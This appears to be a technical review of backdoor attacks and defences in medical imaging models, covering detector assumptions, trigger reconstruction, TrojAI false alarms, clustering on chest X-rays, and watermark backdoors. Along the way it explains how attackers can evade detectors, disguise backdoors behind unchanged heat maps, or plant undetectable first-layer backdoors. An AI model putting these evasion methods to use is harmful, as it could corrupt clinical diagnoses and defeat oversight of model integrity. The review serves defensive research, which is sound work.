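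A toy example shows how an attacker can evade a known detector. The detector reduces each data point to a single number and checks whether these numbers follow the expected distribution. The attacker relabels points and moves them in a direction that leaves this distribution unchanged. Although half of the 150 points were backdoored and the classifier's decision boundary shifted, the numbers did not differ significantly from the expected distribution (p = 0.24).

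### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues found that existing defences rely on four kinds of assumption, often unstated. Defences based on each kind work against some attacks, but natural patterns in medical images can cause problems for all of them.

**Carriers look different inside the network.** Many defences examine the network's internal representation of each training image and remove the outliers. An attacker who expects this can design carriers that blend in. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to look for shortcuts and found that medical artefacts can also stand out without an attack.

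Researchers trained a melanoma classifier on ISIC photographs after adding a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to some of the melanomas. They then grouped the melanoma photographs by the internal features that had contributed most to the prediction. Photographs with the black circle formed one outlying cluster, and photographs with rulers, which were already in the images, formed another. Some of the circles may also have been natural, since many ISIC photographs already have dark edges.

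Pahde and colleagues found that a search for outliers among a model's internal features could miss two of the patterns they had planted: timestamps in images of the digestive tract and static noise in electrocardiograms. They recommend a different analysis for such dominant patterns. They also warn that an outlier may reflect valid medical reasoning that the model rarely uses, so an expert has to inspect it. A dermatologist can tell that a ruler is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but not whether somebody chose the photographs because they contained rulers.

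Some defences assume that a trigger is small or changes the image only slightly. The hat violates this assumption. In X-rays, such a defence might flag a side marker, which is small and stays in one corner, but miss a long drain or a change in contrast across the whole film.

A newer approach examines the direction of the trigger's effect inside the network. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a method that suppresses the features that normally identify a class, then checks whether anything else can still push the model strongly towards that class. In a class without a backdoor, little else should have this effect, so a white square should be easier to find. With a chest drain, the result would probably depend on the reference images. If they included many drains, the method might treat the drain as a normal feature of a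 collapsed lung and miss an attack that used it. If they included none, it might flag the drain even when it was only a natural shortcut.

A defence can look for planted images by checking which training images fail to improve the model's accuracy on the others. This catches many mislabelled images, but attackers can design correctly labelled images that evade it. Films with drains improve accuracy on other films from the same hospital, so the defence would tend to keep them whether or not an insider had selected them to create the shortcut.

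**Some defences assume that natural features have plenty of examples.** They train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, which can guarantee that an attacker who controls only a few images will not change a prediction. The models remain accurate only if they can do without features that appear in fewer images than the attacker controls. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because models need many rare features to do well on new data. In medicine, doing without rare features would mean giving up accuracy on rare diseases.

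### The trigger as the strongest feature

Since every defence needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows more directly from what an attacker wants: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if one more carrier in the training set changes the model's output a lot. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on held-out carriers when the training set contains exactly $k$ others. The strength of the feature is then

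$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The output they use is the margin, the model's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. For a carrier, the label is the one in the training set, even if it is false, so a positive margin means the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose an attacker takes photographs of harmless moles, adds ink and labels them malignant. In this invented example, the margin stays at 1.7 after the sixth carrier:

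| Carriers in the training set, $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average margin, $g(k)$ | −3.0 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Strength, $s(k)$ | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without carriers, the model classifies an inked mole as benign by a wide margin. The third carrier has the largest effect, shifting the margin by 1.3 toward malignant and changing the typical answer to malignant. From six carriers on, the backdoor is at its most effective, but its strength, meaning the effect of adding another carrier, is zero. For an ordinary patch of skin, by comparison, each carrier might add 0.01, however many there are.

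A successful attack has to raise the margin from a low value to a high one, so $s(k)$ must be fairly large at some value of $k$, though not necessarily the one where somebody measures it.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on different random halves of the training set. One network took about 40 seconds to train, and a full set took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. The number of carriers varied between the halves, so they could compare the average margin at different values of $k$.

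This comparison requires knowing which images are carriers, whereas a defender wants to find them. The researchers therefore used the same networks to estimate a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair of images, which says how much the presence of image $i$ in training raises or lowers the margin on image $z$. For any group $G$ of $p$ images, they could then estimate its strength without training more models:

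$$s \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\text{mean}_{i \in G}\, w_{z,i} - \text{mean}_{i \notin G}\, w_{z,i}\right)$$

The result is high when the images in the group raise one another's margins more than the rest of the training set does. Images of inked moles with false labels would do this, since training on each one makes the model more likely to call the others malignant. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the weights are accurate enough, the group with the highest value provably consists of the images with the trigger.

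A defender cannot check every possible group and does not know how large the right one is. Khaddaj and colleagues tried ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. For each size, they started from 1,000 random groups and swapped images in and out as long as this increased the value. They ranked the training images by how often each appeared in the resulting groups, giving more weight to small groups, and removed the top 10%.

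They first tested the assumption, using their knowledge of which images were carriers. In seven of the eight attacks, the estimated strength separated carriers from other images with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.999. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.609. The attackers had relabelled 5% of the training images in that attack, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 carriers. With that many, the model had already learned the trigger fully, as in the right-hand columns of the table, so adding another made no difference.

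Training on random subsets of 30% instead, with about 750 carriers each, raised the AUROC to 0.993. But Khaddaj and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew which images were carriers. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result was correct.

The final ranking, which did not use this knowledge, was less precise, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the highest-ranked images still worked well in all eight cases, including the difficult one, where the researchers used the smaller subsets and removed 20%. After retraining, attack success rates fell from between 16% and 99% to between 0.8% and 3.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

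A competing defence, which assumes that carriers do not help with ordinary images, had slightly lower attack success rates than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight attacks. In the other two, which used correct labels and no added disturbances, it left success rates of 10% and 26%, while the strongest-feature method reduced both to under 4%. The strongest-feature method's assumption therefore seems to cover more kinds of attack, but the method takes considerable computing.

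### When the strongest feature is natural

The method ranks the images in any dataset, attacked or not. Removing 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means removing 5,000. When 1.5% of the images (750) carried the trigger, at least 4,250 of those removed were genuine. In an unattacked dataset, all 5,000 would be genuine. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report a test on such a dataset.

Of the 10,000 chest X-rays, 600 show both a drain and a collapsed lung. Training on some of these 600 films helps the model classify the others, so they might well form the strongest group. The method would then include them in the 1,000 films it removes, as if they were part of an attack, and the hospital would lose 60% of its positive examples.

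The new model might also learn the opposite shortcut. The 90 films that show a drain but no collapsed lung would be less likely to end up in the group, because films with a drain and a positive label make them harder to classify. If they stayed, every remaining film with a drain would be negative, and the model could learn that a drain means a healthy lung. That would be dangerous for patients whose lungs have not yet re-expanded.

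The method could also miss a stronger shortcut because it is too common. Calibration charts appear in about half of the benign photographs studied by Rieger and colleagues. A random half of the collection would still contain thousands of charts, probably more than enough for a model to learn them fully. The charts' measured strength might then be close to zero, even though Nauta and colleagues found that adding a chart changed most of the diagnoses in their experiment.

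The mathematical guarantee does not rule out such mistakes, because it requires the trigger to be stronger only than other features with the same number of carriers. The search covers groups of many sizes, so a natural shortcut with 600 carriers can compete with a trigger that has 100. An attacker might benefit if the shortcut pushed the trigger down the ranking.

Khaddaj and colleagues reasonably reply that if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature more effectively, so a defender has no reason to deal with the trigger first. This makes sense for protecting a model from misuse, but it does not help determine whether anyone misused the training data.

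*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on such attacks, uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" in preference to "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. A group of images found by the strongest-feature method indicates a vulnerability, whether the feature was planted or natural.

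Other ways of tracing a model's answers to its training data have the same limitation. In the sheep experiment, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that the most influential training pictures were those of sheep with the red square. The method also gave the square more importance as more pictures contained it. It would presumably have found the same pictures if the squares had appeared by accident, for example because of a sticker on a farmer's camera.

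### Backdoors that are not in the data

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also gives a proof about undetectable backdoors, but for a different kind of attack. In this attack, a dishonest trainer uses the random numbers in a network and doesn't change the training data.

The proof applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers, $A$, that compresses the input into fewer values. The trainer first chooses a secret list $z$ with an entry of +1 or −1 for every input value. Then they draw the random numbers in such a way that $Az$ is almost zero. For any image $x$,

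$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$. The trainer can use $z$ to produce such pairs at will. This is different from a trigger that moves every image towards one diagnosis, but it could hide a change that ought to affect the output.

The altered table has almost the same probability distribution as an unaltered one, so even someone with all the network's parameters and unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. This part of the proof does not depend on cryptography. If the first layer reduces $n$ input values to $m$, the statistical difference is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 pixels and 100 outputs, that is 0.1, so the best possible test would be right roughly 55% of the time.

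Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that outsiders cannot use the backdoor relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Some modern encryption relies on the same kind of problem. Under this assumption, nobody without the secret can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those found with it. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently.

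The two results therefore call for different precautions. Better knowledge of what belongs in X-rays could weaken the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the first layer, because the X-rays are genuine. Making the trainer use random numbers from an independent source should prevent this first-layer attack, but would not help with inked photographs. The proof also does not cover most of the medical models discussed so far. Networks such as ResNet-50 normally train their first layer instead of leaving it random, and the proof assumes strict limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences.

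An attacker who works only through training labels cannot obtain the same cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger from labelled examples, a defender can learn it too. A defender who has full access to the model and as many examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure.

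Kaneko tested four language models with two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule was easy to learn. When the rule was cryptographically hard, the defender could not recover it, but the attacker could not get the model to learn it either.

Obtaining the examples may still be difficult, and the recovered rule would not show whether somebody had planted it.

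## False alarms in backdoor detectors

Backdoor detectors look for the side effects of a planted trigger, such as a small patch that changes every diagnosis or an odd group of images within one class. A false alarm occurs when an ordinary pattern has the same side effects. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss what the defence does to a model nobody attacked. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and neither dataset contains anything like a chest drain.

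### Reconstructing a trigger

Someone who has a finished model but not its training data can still search for a trigger:

1. Choose a target diagnosis and collect some clean images of other diagnoses.
2. Add the same patch to all of them.
3. Adjust the patch until the model gives the target diagnosis for nearly every image, with a penalty for covering more pixels.
4. Repeat this for every possible target, then compare the sizes of the patches.

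In the notation of Tao and colleagues, slightly simplified, the computer looks for

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\big)\right] + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\delta$ holds the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the image) and 1 (show the patch). The last term sums the mask values, which gives roughly the number of pixels covered, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the patch's size counts. Attackers tend to use small triggers to avoid attention, so an unusually small patch is suspicious.

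*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes how Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, uses patch sizes to identify backdoored classes. The scanner computes the median patch size over all classes, then the median distance of the sizes from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). It flags a class as backdoored if the size of its patch is more than two MADs from the median.

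Suppose a skin model with eight diagnoses needs patches of 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105 and 108 pixels for seven of them, and 40 pixels for benign moles. The median is 99 and the MAD is 5, so the rule flags only the benign class, which falls outside the range of 89 to 109. An attacker could have caused this, but so could calibration charts that appear only beside benign lesions, because a few brightly coloured pixels might then be enough to make the model answer "benign".

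The rule does not work for models with only two diagnoses, which are common in medicine. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are exactly one MAD from it, however different they are. The rule can therefore never flag either class, and a clean result provides no information about the model.

Tao and colleagues also ran three scanners on the models in their survey. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53, and Pixel found 65. The researchers' own broader search found 315. The scanners' detections are false alarms for a hospital checking whether someone attacked its model, but they are still useful warnings that the model is vulnerable to attack.

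### Natural triggers in the TrojAI competition

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran a competition in rounds. In each round, teams received a mixture of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. The models in round 2 classified artificial traffic signs on street photographs. Half of these models had a backdoor, triggered by either a coloured polygon on the sign or a colour filter over the whole picture.

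*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the round 2 training set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones. This figure appears to come from one scanner, since ABS flagged 218 of these models (39.5%) when allowed patches of up to 900 pixels.

Many of the alarms arose because two classes looked nearly the same. In one clean model, the two classes were blue octagonal signs that differed only in the small symbol in the middle. ABS found a small patch that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. Similarly, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing the eye and beak of a junco made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

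The other main cause was the size limit. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a low limit would miss the large ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. Drains and rulers in medical images are long, so a scanner would need a high limit to reconstruct a planted one, and it would probably find many natural patches as well.

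*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower figures. It counts the clean models that at least half the teams misjudged, using each team's best entry. There were 2 such models out of 72 in the round 2 test set, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% over twelve rounds. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a team's best entry could already include a remedy for natural triggers, and a model that only one team misjudged did not count.

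In some rounds, the misjudged models had things in common. In round 5, which used product reviews instead of pictures, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same one of the 11 source datasets. That dataset may have produced more natural weaknesses, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on it. A hospital would face the same uncertainty if a detector developed on street signs flagged its X-ray model.

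Clean models wrongly flagged as backdoored also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. According to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. ABS did raise fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2, but the later analysis suggests that adversarial training does not reliably prevent them.

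Reese and colleagues also optimised patches against traffic-sign models from round 11. After they set aside patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost always. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the competition's results. The gap in success rates may be smaller elsewhere, since one natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ImageNet model worked on 94% of images.

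Whether shortcuts cause false alarms is a separate question. Reese and colleagues proposed a score for how much a clean model depends on an incidental feature. It compares the model's error rates on images of the same class with and without the feature:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is the error rate on $n$ images without the feature, $p'$ the rate on $n'$ images with it, and $p^*$ the rate over both groups. If a model missed 160 of 400 collapsed lungs without a drain and 60 of 600 with one, the score would be about 11, far higher than chance would produce. The researchers tried the score on satellite photographs but left for future work whether clean models with high scores set off more alarms.

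The score would need adjusting for drains anyway. Interpreting it causally assumes that the incidental feature is independent of the true class, but drains matter because they tend to occur with collapsed lungs. A high score could also reflect the size of the collapse, as in the earlier comparisons of patients with and without drains.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between classes

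Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to remove false alarms from the output of scanners such as ABS. They reasoned that a natural trigger consists of features that already distinguish the two classes, like the symbol on the octagon, while an injected trigger adds other features.

Suppose a scanner has found a patch that turns "no collapsed lung" into "collapsed lung". EX-RAY takes a late layer of the network and proceeds as follows:

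1. It finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the classes. Exchanging the values of these features between a healthy film and a collapsed-lung film must exchange the model's answers. Call this set $M_1$.
2. It does the same with healthy films and copies of them that carry the patch. This gives a second set, $M_2$, which describes how the patch works.
3. It calls the patch natural if the two sets overlap enough.

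Both sets are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature, because a feature may need only partial exchange. The test for overlap is

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum M_1,\, \sum M_2\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If $M_1$ contained 20 features, $M_2$ contained 12, and they shared 9, the overlap would be 9 out of 12, or 75%. When the overlap is too small, EX-RAY also tests whether each set can do the other's job. If both can exchange the answers in more than 80% of cases, it calls the patch natural after all.

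The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can also act by suppressing evidence for the original class. For example, it might hide signs of a healthy lung without adding signs of a collapsed one. Versions of EX-RAY that tested only one direction were less accurate overall on the competition models.

The table shows some of the results. The "patch" rows are for polygon triggers in the TrojAI rounds, and the ImageNet models also had patch triggers.

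| Models | Backdoored models found, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Round 2, patch | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 3, patch | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, colour filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patch | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

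Across all tests in this experiment, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost 0% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. On hidden test sets that the organisers scored, it came first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

At these rates, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. Suppose a hospital network scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have an injected backdoor. At the round 2 rates, ABS alone would flag about 9 of the 10 and 391 clean models. With EX-RAY, it would flag about 7 of the 10 and 34 clean models, so roughly five out of six alarms would still be false.

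EX-RAY can also recognise some planted triggers made from natural objects. In one attack, the trigger for the class "bird" combined features of cars and aeroplanes. With a size limit high enough to find such large triggers, ABS flagged all 5 backdoored models but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY still flagged all 5 backdoored models but only 4 clean ones, since cars and aeroplanes share few features with birds.

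EX-RAY failed, however, when the planted trigger resembled a real difference between the classes. In one backdoored model, one class of sign had a red border and the other a white one. The planted trigger was a red polygon, which EX-RAY misclassified as natural.

### What EX-RAY would make of a chest drain

Liu and colleagues did not test medical images, so what follows is an inference from how their method works. The inference assumes that a backdoor scanner could reconstruct a patch with the features of a drain, which may be difficult because drains vary in position and shape.

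In the invented collection of 10,000 chest X-rays, 60% of the films with a collapsed lung show a drain, compared with 1% of the others. If the investigator picks the clean films for EX-RAY from this collection, drain features help distinguish the classes and should end up in $M_1$. EX-RAY would then correctly classify the drain as natural.

Choosing different films could change the verdict. An investigator might prefer untreated patients as reference cases, because a drain makes it harder to judge whether the lung is still collapsed. Then $M_1$ would contain only signs of the collapse, and the drain would look injected. A small sample could also exclude drains by chance. In round 4, the teams had only two to five clean images per class. If positive films are chosen at random, the probability that none shows a drain is 16% with two films and 1% with five.

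A planted trigger made from a real clinical object could also escape detection. The table shows EX-RAY applied to two examples of a drain and two of pen ink. The reference films for the drains come from the training collection. The reference photographs for the ink have correct labels and rarely contain ink.

| How the model came to rely on the pattern | Probable verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
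| Doctors insert drains in patients with collapsed lungs | Natural | Yes |
| An insider deletes films until drains predict every label | Natural | No |
| An attacker relabels inked moles as malignant | Injected | Yes |
| Faulty software gives inked moles the same false labels | Injected | No |

EX-RAY is right only when the attacker's pattern is foreign to the class and the accidental pattern is not. It measures whether a pattern belongs to the visible difference between the classes in a particular set of reference images, and an insider who selects genuine films can make the drain part of that difference.

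An attacker who controls the training can also imitate natural features directly. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that images with the trigger produced internal features similar to those of the target class. At a strong setting, ABS with EX-RAY still caught the backdoor, but it also flagged 65% of the clean models. The imitation lowered the model's accuracy from 89% at the weakest setting to 82%.

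### Looking for odd groups within a class

Someone who has the training images can search them directly for poisoned ones. At each layer, the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* explains that two well-known methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, assume that the representations of poisoned images form a separate cluster or stand out from those of clean images.

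Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both on small chest X-rays. His version of activation clustering works on one class at a time:

1. Record the internal representation of every training image with that label.
2. Reduce each representation to ten numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. Split the images into two clusters, placing each image with the nearer cluster centre.
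4. Flag the smaller cluster if it contains no more than 35% of the class.

The cut-off is necessary because the third step always produces two clusters, even in a perfectly ordinary class.

Spectral signatures use a continuous score. The method subtracts the class average $\bar a$ from each representation $a_i$, finds the direction $v$ along which the class varies most, and calculates

$$s_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

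Images far from the average along this direction get high scores. If the planted trigger causes most of the variation, the poisoned images should score highest.

Tamang added a 3×3-pixel white square to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. He used 4,708 chest X-rays, each shrunk to 28×28 pixels, and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each setting, he trained five networks from different random starting points. The table arranges the results by the share of target-class images that contained the square after poisoning.

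| Images | Share of all images poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

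In the last row, clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs and spectral signatures did little better than guessing, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images with the square. Tamang also combined the two methods into one score, but this could not help because both had failed.

The 35% cut-off probably explains why clustering failed. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so poisoning 10% of all images adds as many false members to the target class as it had real ones. If the clusters separated images with the square from those without it, each would hold about half the class, and the smaller one would exceed the cut-off. Tamang could not confirm this because he did not inspect the clusters.

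He leaves the failure of spectral signatures unexplained, but simple geometry could account for it. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class carries the pattern, and the pattern shifts an image's representation by a distance $d$. The class average then lies between the two groups. Ignoring other variation, the scores are

$$s_{\text{with}} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 d^2, \qquad s_{\text{without}} = \varepsilon^2 d^2$$

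When 10% of the class carries the pattern, these images score 81 times as high as the rest. At 50%, the average is halfway between the two groups, so their scores are equal. The AUROCs in the table mostly fall as the share rises, which fits this account fairly well.

Clustering raised false alarms in two of five runs on the same clean CIFAR-10 data, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 images, about 3% of the collection. It flagged none in the other three runs. Tamang suggests that some networks may happen to separate visual subgroups within a class, such as near-duplicate pictures.

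Clustering raised no false alarms in any run on the clean X-rays, but the classes may not have looked uniform. The method always splits a class into two clusters, so the smaller one must have held more than 35% of its class every time.

### The same method applied to drains

Suppose 1,000 films are labelled as collapsed lungs, and the two clusters are the films with a drain and those without. If 300 films show a drain, the drain cluster is 30% of the class, and the method flags all 300 as poisoned. If 600 films show a drain, the smaller cluster is the 400 without one. That is 40% of the class, so the method flags nothing, even though the model is more likely to rely on drains than in the first case.

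The result is worse when 800 of the positive films show a drain. The smaller cluster is then the 200 films without one, so the method flags the untreated patients. If the hospital deleted these films as poisoned, every remaining positive film would show a drain, much as if an insider had selected them.

Real collections may fall on either side of the cut-off. The two estimates of the share of positive films with a drain in the NIH chest X-rays are 63% and 80%. The method would flag nothing at 63%, but at 80% it would flag the untreated patients. The result depends on how common drains are in the class, and it would be the same whether doctors or an attacker had put the films there.

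Spectral signatures have a similar problem. When 30% of the positive films show drains, the formula scores the films with drains higher, 0.49 against 0.09 if $d$ is 1. When 60% show drains, the films without drains score higher, 0.36 against 0.16. An investigator who deleted films from the top of the ranking would again remove those of untreated patients first.

All this assumes that drains cause the main split. The clusters might instead reflect the direction of the X-ray beam, the patient's sex, the make of the machine, or several of these at once. A radiologist would have to look at the flagged films to find out what they have in common.

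Natural triggers can also go undetected when a model is in use. Tao and colleagues found that activation clustering could not detect inputs containing the natural triggers they had constructed. They also tried STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. A planted trigger usually still controls the prediction after blending, but the natural triggers mixed with the ordinary features of the other images. For patches meant to work on every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the images with triggers in only 4 of 20 ImageNet models.

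### What heat maps can and cannot reveal

A heat map cannot show how a pattern came to be linked with a diagnosis. In the pen-mark experiment by Nikulins and colleagues, the heat map highlighted the ink, but it would have looked the same if faulty software had produced the false labels. Heat maps also help little when the pattern is a change in contrast, whether planted or accidental, because the change affects the whole film.

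A heat map that shows nothing suspicious doesn't rule out an attack. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) planted backdoors in networks that explain their answers by highlighting image regions similar to learned examples. They used skin photographs and bone X-rays, with small patches in the corners as triggers. They trained the model to change its diagnosis when a patch appeared while keeping its internal representation close to the original. The highlighted regions could then stay much the same, with no sign of the patch.

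In the best case, the disguised attack made a skin model change its diagnosis for 91% of images with a patch, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In another version, the model highlighted misleading evidence for the new diagnosis. Both versions require control over training, so the threat comes more from a dishonest supplier than from someone who can only contribute images.

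Liu and colleagues tested attribution methods that find the most important internal features instead of pixels. On the round 2 patch models, one of these methods, DeepLift, cut the false alarms of ABS from 218 to 11, while EX-RAY cut them to 19. But DeepLift kept only 152 of the 254 backdoored models that ABS had found, while EX-RAY kept 198. Importance alone was a poor guide to where the trigger came from, because a feature can be important for a diagnosis without distinguishing it from another diagnosis.

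### No tests with real medical artefacts

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a backdoor detector raises false alarms over real drains, ink or rulers in medical images. Tamang's study comes closest, but it used a synthetic square as the trigger and did not examine natural artefacts. In its 28 by 28 pixel images, a thin tube or a ruler's markings would be hard to see.

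His clean X-ray result also rests on only five networks, all trained on the same films. Even if these were five independent tests, finding no alarms would be compatible with an underlying alarm rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Results on small images may also not carry over to full-size films. When Abad and colleagues re-tested existing defences, several worked well on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only one still did on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied.

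A useful test would start with X-rays of well-documented origin and vary the share of collapsed-lung images that show a drain, for example from 10% to 90%. Researchers could train several untampered models at each level and count how many the detectors flag. They would also need to record which X-rays the detectors flag, because a hospital responding to an alarm would delete either the images with drains or those of untreated patients, depending on which were flagged.

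## Deliberate triggers set off by ordinary images

One study measured how often ordinary medical images set off an ownership watermark, a backdoor that a model's owner plants to recognise stolen copies. If clean images often set it off, the watermark response is weak evidence that a model was stolen or that an image contains a trigger.

### How a backdoor can serve as a watermark

An owner who suspects that a rival has copied a model can usually send images to the rival's product but not inspect its parameters. The usual procedure is as follows:

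1. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give an unusual response to a secret trigger.
2. The owner later sends images with the trigger to the suspected copy and counts the responses.
3. The owner compares the count with what an independently trained model would give.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, watermarked models using 100 abstract pictures as triggers, each with a random label. The watermarked models returned all 100 labels. Models without the watermark returned 7% of them on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, so they did no better than guessing. The owner also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the pictures and labels in advance, which keeps them secret but prevents the owner from swapping them after seeing a rival's model.

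Abstract pictures are unlikely to appear in a clinic by accident, but a rival could easily recognise them and refuse to answer. A trigger added to a genuine medical image attracts less attention, but it may resemble something that such images naturally contain.

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out that a watermark can also be a security risk, because anyone who discovers a trigger with a fixed response can use it to control the model. In one version of the paper's alternative, images with the trigger get random labels during training, so the model's predictions for those images are wrong in unpredictable ways.

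### A watermark in the probabilities

Yu and colleagues designed StealthMark for medical segmentation models that outline a single structure, such as a polyp (a growth in the bowel). A conventional backdoor would make such a model mark background as polyp, or polyp as background, whenever the trigger appears. If an ordinary image happened to set off the trigger, it could ruin the outline of that patient's polyp.

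StealthMark instead uses the probabilities behind the outline. The model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the polyp, and software marks the pixels above a cut-off, say 0.5. Training teaches the model to raise the background probabilities from about 0 to 0.05 when the trigger is present. The outline stays the same because 0.05 is still far below the cut-off. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}(p_j - \delta)^2$$

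where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary segmentation loss, $B$ is the set of background pixels in an image with the trigger, $p_j$ is the probability at pixel $j$, $\delta$ is the target of 0.05, and $\lambda$ sets how much the watermark counts. Another version lowers the probabilities inside the structure, for example from 1 to 0.85.

A simple classifier, the detector, then uses the probabilities to determine whether the image carried the trigger. If it detects the trigger, the owner produces a scannable QR code using LIME, a technique that covers parts of an image in turn and measures how the output changes. The code seems to add no evidence of its own, because the owner supplies the QR pattern and it appears only after the detector has found the trigger. The method also fails if the rival's product returns only finished outlines, because the detector needs the probabilities.

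Yu and colleagues tested four triggers: random noise, a piece of text, a coloured patch and a black edge. The default size was 1/64 of the image width, or four pixels in most experiments. They trained five networks on each of four collections: colonoscopy images, heart ultrasound, heart MRI and photographs of the retina. A random half of the images in each collection carried the trigger, in both training and testing.

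### How often clean images set off the detector

The colonoscopy images were the obvious place to look for accidental triggers, since many have black borders and on-screen text from the equipment. Yu and colleagues ran the detector on clean images from the 798-image test set. The table gives the false positive rates for three networks: nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset; Swin-UNet, which uses a transformer; and SAM, a large network pre-trained on everyday photographs.

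| Trigger | nnU-Net | Swin-UNet | SAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black edge | 55.94% | 52.51% | 43.45% |
| Text | 23.81% | 27.91% | 0.0012% |
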